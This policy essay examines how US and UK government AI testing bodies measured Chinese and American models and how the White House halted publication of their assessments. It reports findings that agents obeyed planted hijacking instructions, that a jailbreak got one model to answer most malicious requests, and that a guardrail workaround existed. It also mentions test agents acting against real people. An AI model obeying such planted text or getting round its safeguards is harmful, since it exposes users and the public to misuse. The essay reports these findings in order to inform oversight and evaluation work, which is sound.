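| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mainly Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 9 capability benchmarks, hijacking and safeguards | Similar to GPT-5.2, released 6 months earlier |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Leading American cyber models | An exploit benchmark and a cyber range | Well behind the leaders, ahead of GLM-5.2 |

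The first evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones most in software engineering and hacking. On one set of hacking problems, GPT-5 solved 74% and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40%. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to obey planted instructions than those built on leading American models. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

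The political test used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. NIST's headline was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading party narratives as the American ones. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the underlying rates as about 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek, and 2–3% for the American models. The fourfold comparison and the 5% English rate are both accurate, but they leave very different impressions.

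In the press release, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluators had measured how models behaved, not whether American companies should avoid foreign suppliers.

Wording can also influence readers more subtly. In its December report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI called the model "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. In the report's table, both models scored 40% on one hacking benchmark, but on the other Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5%, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1. One writer could call that improvement "modest" in good faith, but another could have called the results "mixed".

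The three reports of 2026 are more restrained, and none includes a political test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model was "probably" the most capable open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. CAISI printed the developer's claims next to its own findings and credited the model where it did well. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against the model. Its safeguards were uneven, since it refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building a working exploit.

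A president can still dictate the terms evaluators use. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the September 2026 order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in their reports, on the grounds that it better captures the technology's promise. Agencies would have to use the term even when reporting that a model falls for simple hijacking attacks.

### Are the measurements fair?

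DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best case for studying how the choice of tests affects results, because different tests gave very different estimates of how far it trailed American models. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose put it level with American models about two months old, while CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI combines benchmarks with a method from school exams, item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability *θ* and each task as a question with a difficulty *δ*. The chance that a model solves a task is

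1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI fits these numbers to all the results and rescales ability so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap that multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5's expected chance is about 93%.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that three benchmarks account for much of this gap. CAISI ran only part of its hacking benchmark on V4 and estimated the rest. It built the second, PortBench, and keeps it private. It used its own scoring method for the third, the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2.

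CAISI's weighting makes the objection more serious. CAISI gives five subject areas equal weight and splits each area's weight equally among its benchmarks. Of the nine benchmarks V4 was tested on, the hacking and abstract reasoning benchmarks are each the only one in their area, and PortBench is one of two in software engineering. The three disputed benchmarks therefore carry 20%, 20% and 10% of the weight, half the total. Brand and Lambert cite a similar index from the research group Epoch AI, which put the gap between open and closed models at three to seven months.

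They also complain that CAISI gave every model the same simple software tools, although developers train models to work with more elaborate ones. This could understate what all the models can do. Brand and Lambert disagree about what better tests would show, with Brand placing the open models closer to the leaders than Lambert does.

CAISI has reasonable answers to much of this criticism. Identical tools and budgets make a comparison easier to interpret. Developers may have trained their models on public tests, so it is useful to know whether the models do worse on private ones. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it had set up the model properly. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used the developer's recommended prompt, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. An evaluator trying to make Chinese models look bad would probably not have taken these steps.

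The choice of comparison models matters most in cost comparisons. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. In 2026 CAISI explained that it had excluded American models that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek's V4 or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, by up to 53%. The department had boasted about American AI's lower cost, so this result is some evidence that the scientists could still report unwelcome findings.

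Other omissions limit how far the 2025 results apply. MeriTalk noted that the U.S. models tested did not include Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. The figures for "U.S. models" therefore describe products from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Grok might have done worse on security. Tom's Hardware pointed out that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's newly released V3.2.

### Why these models, and why these words?

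A report can measure accurately and still be slanted by its choice of what to test. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls CAISI's 2025 report a political "hit piece". He makes AI models without safeguards, so he has a stake in the argument, but several of his points don't depend on that. He asks why CAISI left out open models such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral, since weak safeguards may be common to open models in general. (CAISI did include OpenAI's open model gpt-oss.) He also asks why nobody tested American models for American bias. He stresses that the report found no backdoors, while terms like "adversary AI" encouraged readers to imagine some.

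His claim that the security threat is "not in the model" is overstated. Running DeepSeek on a private computer keeps data out of China, but a model that obeys planted instructions can leak its owner's passwords wherever it runs. CAISI ran the later open models on its own cloud servers, so the results for those models don't depend on a Chinese company's website.

There are also good reasons to study Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that they are widely used in the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track. It compared them to the cheap Huawei network equipment that the United States later paid billions to remove. CAISI reported in 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

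Tests outside the American government support some of the findings. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's guidance from them. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a Chinese state research institute rated nine of 15 Chinese models as medium risk in safety tests.

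But American models can have the same faults. American Security Project's *Evidence of CCP Censorship, Propaganda in U.S. LLM Responses* (2025) found that popular American chatbots repeated Chinese Communist Party propaganda on some topics. CAISI was right to examine Chinese models, and its measurements look broadly credible. Hartford's better objection is that CAISI was told to examine a particular country's models when it could have been told to test for a particular fault.

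### Rules that make steering harder

An evaluation body could publish its criteria for choosing models. For example, it might test any model, from any country, that exceeds a set score on a screening test or a set number of downloads. DeepSeek's models would probably have qualified on either measure. Kimi K2 Thinking would have had a weaker case on downloads, because in its first month it had less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. Similar criteria for comparison models would stop anyone from choosing them after seeing the scores to make a result look better. CAISI's filter for DeepSeek V4 was a good start, though it didn't define "significantly".

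Evaluators can also choose their tests and set their thresholds before they see any results. CAISI says it did this with V4's benchmarks, but without a dated public record, outsiders have to take its word. Such records seem to have mattered in medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that 17 of 30 large American heart trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, after researchers had to register their plans. Other changes in research may explain part of the drop.

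A test plan fixed in advance should still allow changes, as long as each one is dated and explained. Because of how Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3, evaluators could run only some of their cyber tests, and a rigid plan would have left them with nothing to report. Fixing a plan in advance also doesn't help if a minister has already slanted it, so it works best alongside published selection criteria.

Where possible, scorers should not know whose model they are marking. In a 2012 review of medical trials, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received exaggerated its effect, measured as an odds ratio, by about 36% on average. Many AI benchmarks don't have this problem, because a computer checks whether the code works or the model found the hidden file. Hiding the model's origin helps most when someone has to judge how useful an answer about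 biology would be to an attacker. It helps less with political questions, where an answer praising the party's commitment to stability shows where the model came from.

NIST's new testing platform grades models on data that only NIST supplies (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but unlike blind scoring, it doesn't prevent scorers from knowing whose model they are grading.

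Ministers should give written reasons when they direct evaluators. Kyle did this in February 2025, when he explained the change in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee and put a copy in the libraries of both Houses. Britain already has a stricter rule for spending. If a minister insists on spending that a department's top official considers poor value, the official can demand a written direction, which the government normally publishes. A similar rule would let UK AISI's directors ask for a written order before dropping a test. It would work against informal pressure, such as a hint over the telephone, only if staff could ignore instructions that nobody will put in writing.

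Outside review and replication catch errors that the other safeguards miss. Replication is easier with open models, because any laboratory can download the same weights. But private benchmarks hinder it, and small differences in set-up can change the results. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 gives the model a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of building attacks from known software flaws. Six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the same model at 24%, possibly because the set-up had changed. A second laboratory would need the full settings to find out.

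In the Kimi K3 assessment, the model reached step 17 of UK AISI's 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It finished the attack once in ten attempts. Two governments stood behind these numbers, so neither could easily have changed them alone. But a joint report with shared methods can repeat a shared mistake, and separate tests would be a stronger check. (A general ranking by Artificial Analysis placed K3 third in the world that month, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). This doesn't contradict the cyber result, but it shows how much depends on the choice of subject.)

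Some of these safeguards need adapting when tests are secret or a model is about to come out:

| Safeguard | Classified tests | Fast release schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Published selection criteria | Mostly, leaving out secret threats | Yes, if written beforehand |
| Tests and thresholds fixed in advance | Yes, if the plan stays sealed | Yes, with a standing plan |
| Blind scoring | Yes | Yes if automated, harder with human experts |
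| Written reasons for directions | Yes, sent to a committee with security clearance | Yes |
| Outside review and replication | Only by people with clearance | Usually after publication |

Evaluators can make later changes to a secret test plan detectable by publishing its hash, a short code calculated from the text. The code doesn't reveal the plan, but changing even one word of the plan changes the code. An inspector with clearance can later check whether the plan matches the published code.

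Publishing quickly mainly rules out careful review beforehand. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment 31 days after the model's release, and the two governments published theirs on Kimi K3 after seven. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). Three days may be enough to run a standing set of automated tests, but hardly enough for outside experts to repeat them. The Kimi K3 assessment offers a sensible compromise. The two governments labelled it preliminary, explained that the overall cyber score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and gave that score a wider margin of error.

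## Who controls publication

The American and British governments published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, about six weeks after White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of AI models. The instruction didn't limit what CAISI could test, but people outside the government could no longer count on reading the results.

### The American halt, May to December 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Within a week the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) found that the link first led to an error page and then to CAISI's own site. The department did not immediately explain why. A Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times later reported that White House officials had told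 CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order on AI.

President Trump signed that order, with its plan for secret cyber tests, on 2 June. The following week, according to the Journal's sources, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models and sharing its results inside the government.

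The sources for the instruction are anonymous, but Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, took the reports seriously enough to object. In a letter of 30 June, he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had warned American businesses about unsafe models through its work on DeepSeek. He also noted that the June order lets the director of the NSA decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI formally answers to the commerce secretary, but Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, evidently because he thought the White House controlled publication.

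The White House never published a security reason for stopping the reports. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that the whole administration was working together on AI and that Cairncross was protecting the American people. There is still a reasonable case for some secrecy, because hostile governments can use a detailed report to learn which model is worth stealing, and criminals can use it to learn which attacks a model is good at. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for security to count for more in evaluations, and Anthropic's Mythos had recently proved capable of cyberattacks.

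The Journal also describes a struggle over who would run the testing. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say, and others were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group the work CAISI was already doing. No public evidence connects the halt to a particular finding. There is also little sign that developers asked for the halt, since OpenAI was lobbying to preserve CAISI's power at the time.

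The halt had exceptions. In July CAISI published its assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The text on Kimi K3 mostly treats American models as a group. On 41 tasks that involved attacking the software behind the Chrome browser, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the strongest models gained it on an average of 20 tasks. Four publicly released closed models had completed the 32-step network attack, one in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 7. The text doesn't name these four, so readers can't tell from it which models were better at hacking than Kimi K3.

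On 3 August, five Democratic senators complained about a related kind of secrecy, the administration's unexplained limits on who could use advanced models. They warned that customers might switch to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could cut off American ones, MeriTalk reported. Ten days later Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the commerce secretary to justify, by 1 September, both the removal of the agreements and the blocking of the reports. He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda in Chinese models. However, the report on DeepSeek V4 in May, before the halt, had no political test either, so CAISI may have stopped running those tests rather than withheld their results.

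The White House finished its framework for testing models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). If the halt was meant to last only while officials implemented the June order, the framework's completion would have been a natural time to end it. In November the Associated Press still described CAISSI as having stopped publishing its research, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. Cairncross lost his job that month, which an unnamed source in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* blamed on his lack of credentials. I found no public sign that anyone withdrew the instruction when he left.

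CAISSI has not stopped publishing entirely. On 5 December, NIST's news page listed two new CAISSI documents. One advises developers on handling incidents while they train and test models. The other is a draft guide to measuring how much a model improves what a person can do, and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Scale AI had also published results for about 30 models on the chemistry test it built with CAISSI. The best models got roughly 67% of the questions right, and FedScoop reported that models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. CAISSI can therefore still explain how to test models, and a partner company can publish scores, but the latest government assessment of a model on the December page is the Kimi K3 assessment.

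Outsiders had never seen much of CAISI's work on American models. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including some of models that are still unreleased. NIST's news list from early June shows only two reports devoted to a new American model, both from joint tests with Britain in late 2024. The public therefore can't tell how many reports, if any, the June instruction held back.

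### What Britain published in the same months

UK AISI kept publishing and named American models, as in its reports on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks and on Zero Energy. The only government account Americans could read of how well the newest OpenAI model could break into a network was the British one. UK AISI also published bad news about itself, including the August accident in which its test agents acted against real people.

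The comparison is better evidence that UK AISI is open than that it is independent. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has a legal duty to publish, so a British minister could probably have stopped UK AISI's reports as informally as the White House stopped CAISI's.

Reports published by UK AISI don't fully replace reports from CAISI. CAISI can test models in classified settings with experts from across the American government, so it may know about dangers that British testers haven't seen. In September, the White House asked developers to hold back their newest models from UK AISI, which put the British reports on those models at risk too.

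### How suppression spoils good news

Suppressing bad findings also makes good ones less believable. Suppose that evaluators test 1,000 models, of which 20% are dangerous. The test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

| | Adverse finding | No adverse finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Safe models | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

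If the evaluators publish every adverse finding, 740 models have no adverse report, and 20 of those are dangerous. A company deciding whether to use one can therefore put the chance that it is dangerous at 2.7% (20/740), down from 20% before the test.

Now suppose a minister suppresses half of the adverse findings, chosen without regard to whether they are correct. Another 130 models now have no adverse report, 90 of them dangerous. The chance of danger becomes (20 + 90)/(740 + 130), or 12.6%. If the minister suppresses every adverse finding, it becomes 200/1,000, or 20%, which is what the company would have guessed without any testing. In general, if the minister suppresses a share *s* of the adverse findings, the chance is

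(0.02 + 0.18*s*) / (0.74 + 0.26*s*)

The test is equally accurate in all three cases. The developers of the 720 safe models that passed lose out too, because customers can no longer tell their models from the ones whose reports were suppressed.

Suspicion has a similar effect. If a reader thinks there is a one in four chance that the government suppresses all adverse reports, and otherwise expects it to suppress none, the reader will put the chance that a model without an adverse report is dangerous at about 8%, three times the true figure for a government that suppresses nothing. An honest minister therefore has a reason to want rules that make suppression impossible, or at least obvious.

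The calculation assumes that readers know only that no adverse report has appeared. They could work out more if they knew which models the evaluators had tested. Suppose the evaluators publish every favourable result and the minister suppresses every adverse one. The tested models without a report are then the 260 with adverse findings, and 180 of those, or 69%, are dangerous. Silence about a tested model would therefore be more damaging than many critical reports. A public register of tests, with each model's name and the date testing began, would be very useful because it would let readers make this inference. The removal of the May announcement matters for the same reason, since it was one of the few places where people could learn whose models CAISI was testing.

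Selective publication has distorted the record in medicine. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues took 74 antidepressant trials registered with the American drug regulator and compared them with the journal articles about them. The regulator considered about half of the trials positive, but 94% of those published in journals looked positive, because most of the unfavourable trials were either left unpublished or given a more flattering interpretation. Companies and journals did this, but ministers who controlled publication could mislead readers in the same way.

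### A date, a signature and a short guest list

The simplest protection is a duty to publish by a set date, which H.R. 9363 lacks. The deadline could be a fixed time after the test or the day the developer releases the model, whichever is later. The law could allow a report to be withheld only under a written exception.

A deadline also needs somebody to enforce it. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year of completing them. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that only 41% of the trials due to report had met the deadline, and by then the government had not fined anybody for missing it. An evaluation body is unlikely to enforce a deadline against itself, so the law might do better to make the report public automatically on the due date unless someone signs an order to stop it.

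In Britain, the code of practice for official statistics lets the chief statistician, or the senior statistician in each department, decide the content and timing of releases. Ministers can comment on the figures afterwards, but separately. The equivalent for AI would be to let the technical head of the evaluation body approve each report and its summary, and to forbid anyone above that person from editing either. This works only if a minister can't easily dismiss the technical head.

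British rules also limit early access to official statistics, and since 2008 they have generally given ministers and officials no more than 24 hours before publication. In 2017 the Office for National Statistics, which produces most of the important economic figures, ended early access to its own releases almost completely. Alexander Kurov, Alessio Sancetta and Marketa Halova Wolfe later found that before the change, the pound had tended to move ahead of a release in the direction the figures would justify, which suggests leaks, and that this stopped afterward.

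These rules don't cover UK AISI's reports, which aren't official statistics, and Burnham had the Zero Energy results before the public did. AI testers couldn't simply copy a 24-hour limit, because if a model can exploit an unknown flaw in hospital software, the NCSC and the software's maker need to know weeks before everybody else. The minister's press office doesn't help fix the flaw, so it doesn't need the same notice. A sensible rule would let security staff and the developer see the findings early, require a published list of everyone who did, and give politicians a day at most unless they have an emergency to manage. The evaluators would finish the text before any politician read it.

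Another reason for a short list is that people could profit from seeing a report early. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) noted that on the day Trump signed the June order, Anthropic disclosed that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Once a developer's shares are publicly traded, an official who reads an adverse report before its release will have information worth a lot of money.

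### Secret annexes and reports to legislators

Evaluators can often publish the finding while keeping the dangerous details secret. The House Homeland Security Committee did this in November with its report on Chinese AI models, which has public findings and recommendations and a classified annex. The senators who wrote to the administration in August asked for a reply in the same form. For an AI test, the public part could name the model and version, describe the kind of attack, and give the number of successes and the main limitations. The annex could contain the prompts, the route into the network, and the flaws the model used.

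When a report is split into a public summary and a classified annex, the caveats or the bad news can end up in the annex. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced a secret assessment of Iraq's weapons and a public version of it. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version had dropped many of the caveats and played down disagreements between agencies, so it sounded more certain than the analysts were. To prevent this, the same technical head could sign both parts, and a reviewer with security clearance could certify that the summary fairly represents the full report.

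Evaluators could also report straight to legislators, as the Pentagon's weapons-testing office does. A committee that receives the full report when the minister does will notice if the public version is missing or different. Members with clearance can read the annex, and they can call the evaluators to a closed hearing if something seems wrong. But secrecy rules may forbid members to tell voters what they learned, and those in the governing party may not want to.

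Whoever clears the committee's own report for publication can delay it. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sent its report on Russian interference to Prime Minister Boris Johnson on 17 October 2019. He didn't clear it before the general election that December, and the public couldn't read it until July 2020. The government said it was following the normal process. Because it had no deadline, outsiders couldn't tell a slow security review from a political delay. A report on an AI model could be obsolete after nine months, so a committee would need a clearance deadline of perhaps two or three weeks.

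| Rule | What it prevents | How a hostile minister could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish by a set date | Indefinite delay | Cancel the test before it produces a result |
| Technical head controls the text | Political editing | Replace the head |
| Limits on early sight | Spin and leaks before release | Ask for an informal briefing |
| Public summary, classified annex | Hiding a whole report to protect a few details | Move the bad news to the annex |
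| Reports sent directly to legislators | Keeping the finding inside the executive | Overclassify it |

### Scientific integrity after the "gold standard" order

Most large American science agencies also have scientific integrity policies, which are internal rules against falsifying research. Many of these policies forbid officials to suppress or alter findings for political reasons. They typically let scientists correct a document that misrepresents their work, and give them a way to file complaints. The Biden White House strengthened the policies in January 2023, when it published a framework directing agencies to ban political interference explicitly and to appoint a scientific integrity official, normally from the career staff.

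On 23 May 2025 Trump signed an order called *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It told agencies to revoke the rule changes they had made under Biden's policy and to use the rules that existed on 19 January 2021 until they wrote new ones. Few scientists would object to any of the order's nine standards for agencies' science, which include reproducibility, openness about error and uncertainty, and acceptance of negative results.

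The objections are mainly about enforcement. Each agency head must put a "senior appointee", who will usually be a political appointee, in charge of handling alleged violations. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order, arguing that it would let political officials punish researchers whose findings they disliked. The White House replied that the order would restore public trust after years of unreliable research and poor communication, particularly during the pandemic. Both could be right. Strict standards improve research when a neutral person applies them, but every study has weaknesses, so an official could use the same standards to reject any unwelcome study. For example, a hostile appointee could easily use the warnings in UK AISI's report on Zero Energy, such as the one about accidental extra access, to reject the report.

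The White House issued guidance in June 2025, and in August agencies began reporting how they would apply the order. American scientists still have integrity policies, but the explicit protections added under Biden have lost their presidential backing, and a political appointee can now judge complaints. An evaluator at CAISI who thought an official had suppressed a result for political reasons might have to complain to a colleague of that official.

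The order could also help evaluators because it directs agencies to publish the data and analysis behind scientific information that will have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. A finding that a widely used model can break into company networks would seem to qualify. However, the order makes exceptions for national security and confidential business information, and AI tests involve both. Evaluators could cite the order when arguing for publication, but they would have no remedy under it if the agency refused, because it creates no right that an outsider could enforce in court.

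### When is secrecy about security?

Some secrecy is justified. Nobody should publish instructions for making a biological weapon to prove that a model can write them. Test questions often have to stay private too, because a developer could otherwise train its next model on them. But these reasons for withholding questions and answers rarely justify withholding the score.

The case for withholding the score itself is strongest before a model's release, when a foreign intelligence service may not know that the model exists or is worth stealing. The case weakens once anyone can pay to use the model, because attackers can then test its abilities themselves, while most of the hospitals and banks that need to defend themselves can't. CAISI has also published its results on Chinese models, which makes it hard to argue that such results are always too dangerous to publish. The government might still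 have a good reason to treat an American model differently, for instance if the developer had shared it in confidence.

Since outsiders can't read the secret material, they have to judge secrecy by the procedure. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information has fairly good answers to the four questions that matter:

| | The 2009 classification order | The June 2026 halt |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | An identified official with the authority to classify | Cairncross and other White House officials, according to unnamed sources |
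| On what written criteria? | Damage to national security that the official can describe | None published |
| For how long? | Until a set date or event, normally within 10 years and at most 25 | While the government put the order into effect, but reports were still stopped in November |
| With what review? | Challenges by officials with access, and an appeals panel | None known, apart from questions in Congress |

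The 2009 order also forbids officials to classify information to hide a mistake or prevent embarrassment. But an instruction to stop publishing unclassified reports isn't classification, so none of these rules applied to the halt. Nobody had to sign anything, describe the expected damage or choose an end date. The weak procedure doesn't prove that the motive was political, but an official with a political motive could have done the same thing.

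Officials can also use formal classification for bad reasons. As solicitor general in 1971, Erwin Griswold argued that newspapers should not print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication. He thought that officials who classify too much mainly worry about embarrassment. Written criteria work much better when someone whom the information wouldn't embarrass checks how officials apply them.

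For AI tests, 10 years is also far too long. Software security offers a better model. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the company 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details whether or not the flaw is fixed. An evaluation body could withhold dangerous details for 90 days at a time, with each renewal requiring a written reason and review by someone outside the minister's chain of command. Some details, such as a recipe for a pathogen, would stay secret indefinitely because human vulnerability to disease can't be patched like a software flaw. The evaluation body could still publish the number of findings withheld and how long each had been withheld, which would not help an attacker.

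## Influence on decisions and democratic accountability

Evaluators can choose their own tests, publish every result and still have no effect on what their government does. The main drawback of distance from politicians is that nobody has to listen to the findings. In June 2026 the US government blocked two of Anthropic's models, and the government's own testers seem to have had little to do with the decision.

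### The Mythos and Fable decision

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a version of Mythos, the company's most advanced model, with extra guardrails for public use. Two days later Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, warned the White House that users could get round those guardrails. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, which makes the warning more credible, and it was responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*.

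Over the next 24 hours, senior officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* names seven of them, including the treasury secretary, the commerce secretary and the national cyber director, but nobody from CAISI. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

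| June 2026 | What happened | CAISI's known part |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Anthropic released Fable 5 | Seems to have tested it around this time |
| 11 | Amazon's head warned the White House | None reported |
| 12 | Officials talked to Anthropic, then imposed controls | None reported |
| 15 | Officials and Anthropic held technical meetings | CAISI's head, Chris Fall, took part |
| 26 | Approved organisations regained access to Mythos 5 | Not stated |
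| 30 | The Commerce Department lifted the controls | Not stated |

Fall also reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but Transformer found that his office was only peripherally involved in the decision. The office had an equally small part in delaying and then approving OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

CAISI could have been useful, because much of the dispute was about facts. Anthropic argued that the workaround was narrow and that other public models had similar ones. More than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the controls, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. They wrote that GPT-5.5 and a Chinese Kimi model, among others, could also find security flaws in software. A tester could check this by giving the same tasks to those models and to Fable with the workaround. CAISI already had hacking results for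 GPT-5.5 from its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4. No such comparison is public, and the White House told CAISI to stop publishing assessments around the time of the dispute.

But no test could have settled the whole dispute. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Others complained that Anthropic had released Fable without waiting for the government to set up the clearinghouse meant to review such models. If officials were reacting to the company's behavior, measurements of its model were largely irrelevant. CAISI may also have had little influence without being overruled, because its results may have supported the controls. The public record doesn't show whether they did.

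The reopening was just as opaque. Lutnick wrote in a letter that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Four days later he posted that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but he didn't say who had done the analysis. CAISI may have done it, since it is part of his department. If so, it had more influence than Transformer thought, but nobody outside the government can check its work.

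### Moving CAISSI closer to the White House

The Fable episode is good evidence for the view that evaluators should be closer to senior decision-makers. The government took about a day to decide, and most of the people involved worked in the White House or ran a department. A finding that has to pass from a tester through NIST and an under secretary to the commerce secretary could easily arrive too late.

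In October a White House official gave a similar reason for the plan to have three senior CAISSI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The official told The Information, in a story relayed by Reuters, that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. The official's reported comments don't explain what the problems were. Moe's argument about responsiveness implies that any president would want to make this move.

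Supporters also hope it will bring prominence and money. This is plausible, because the White House budget office writes the president's budget request to Congress and could easily overlook a unit of 30 people. But Congress decides how much to provide, and in November CAISSI's allocation was still $10 million a year.

The timing weakens the case. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI in about April, two months before the Fable decision. Cairncross took part in the June talks, so CAISI already had a possible route to the people deciding. Yet it remained on the edge of the decision, and in the same month Cairncross was among the officials who told it to stop publishing assessments. The White House seems to have gained control over CAISI's reports before CAISI gained much influence over the White House. (Lutnick's invitation may have taken a while to have any effect,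 so this isn't conclusive.)

Critics fear that officials will alter or mute the findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy for the public, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result. The halt in publication is closer to what the critics feared, though it began before the reported transfer. A more direct reporting line could also make it much harder for a tester to report that a model is unsafe if the tester's boss has already assured the president that it is safe.

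Closeness can also end when one person leaves. Cairncross was no longer in the job by late November, about six weeks after the transfer plan became public, so anyone who had moved to work for him would already have had a new boss. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, is running the cyber office until the Senate confirms a successor. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* lists the NSA, the Treasury and Pentagon research officials among those he has worked with on AI and cybersecurity, but not the Commerce Department.

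Evaluators need to be present when officials make decisions, but they don't need to work for those officials. The argument for closeness combines the two, though a government could separate them. For example, a CAISSI scientist could brief the White House while NIST continued to set that scientist's pay and decide on promotions. H.R. 9363 would take roughly this approach by giving the director a seat in White House discussions.

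### UK AISI and the prime minister

UK AISI is now closer to its head of government than CAISSI is. When Burnham took office in July 2026, he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute since 2023. Responsibility for the institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). (At the end of November, the institute's website still named the old department as its parent.)

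The institute was also linked to the prime minister through Jade Leung, who was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new unit in the prime minister's office.

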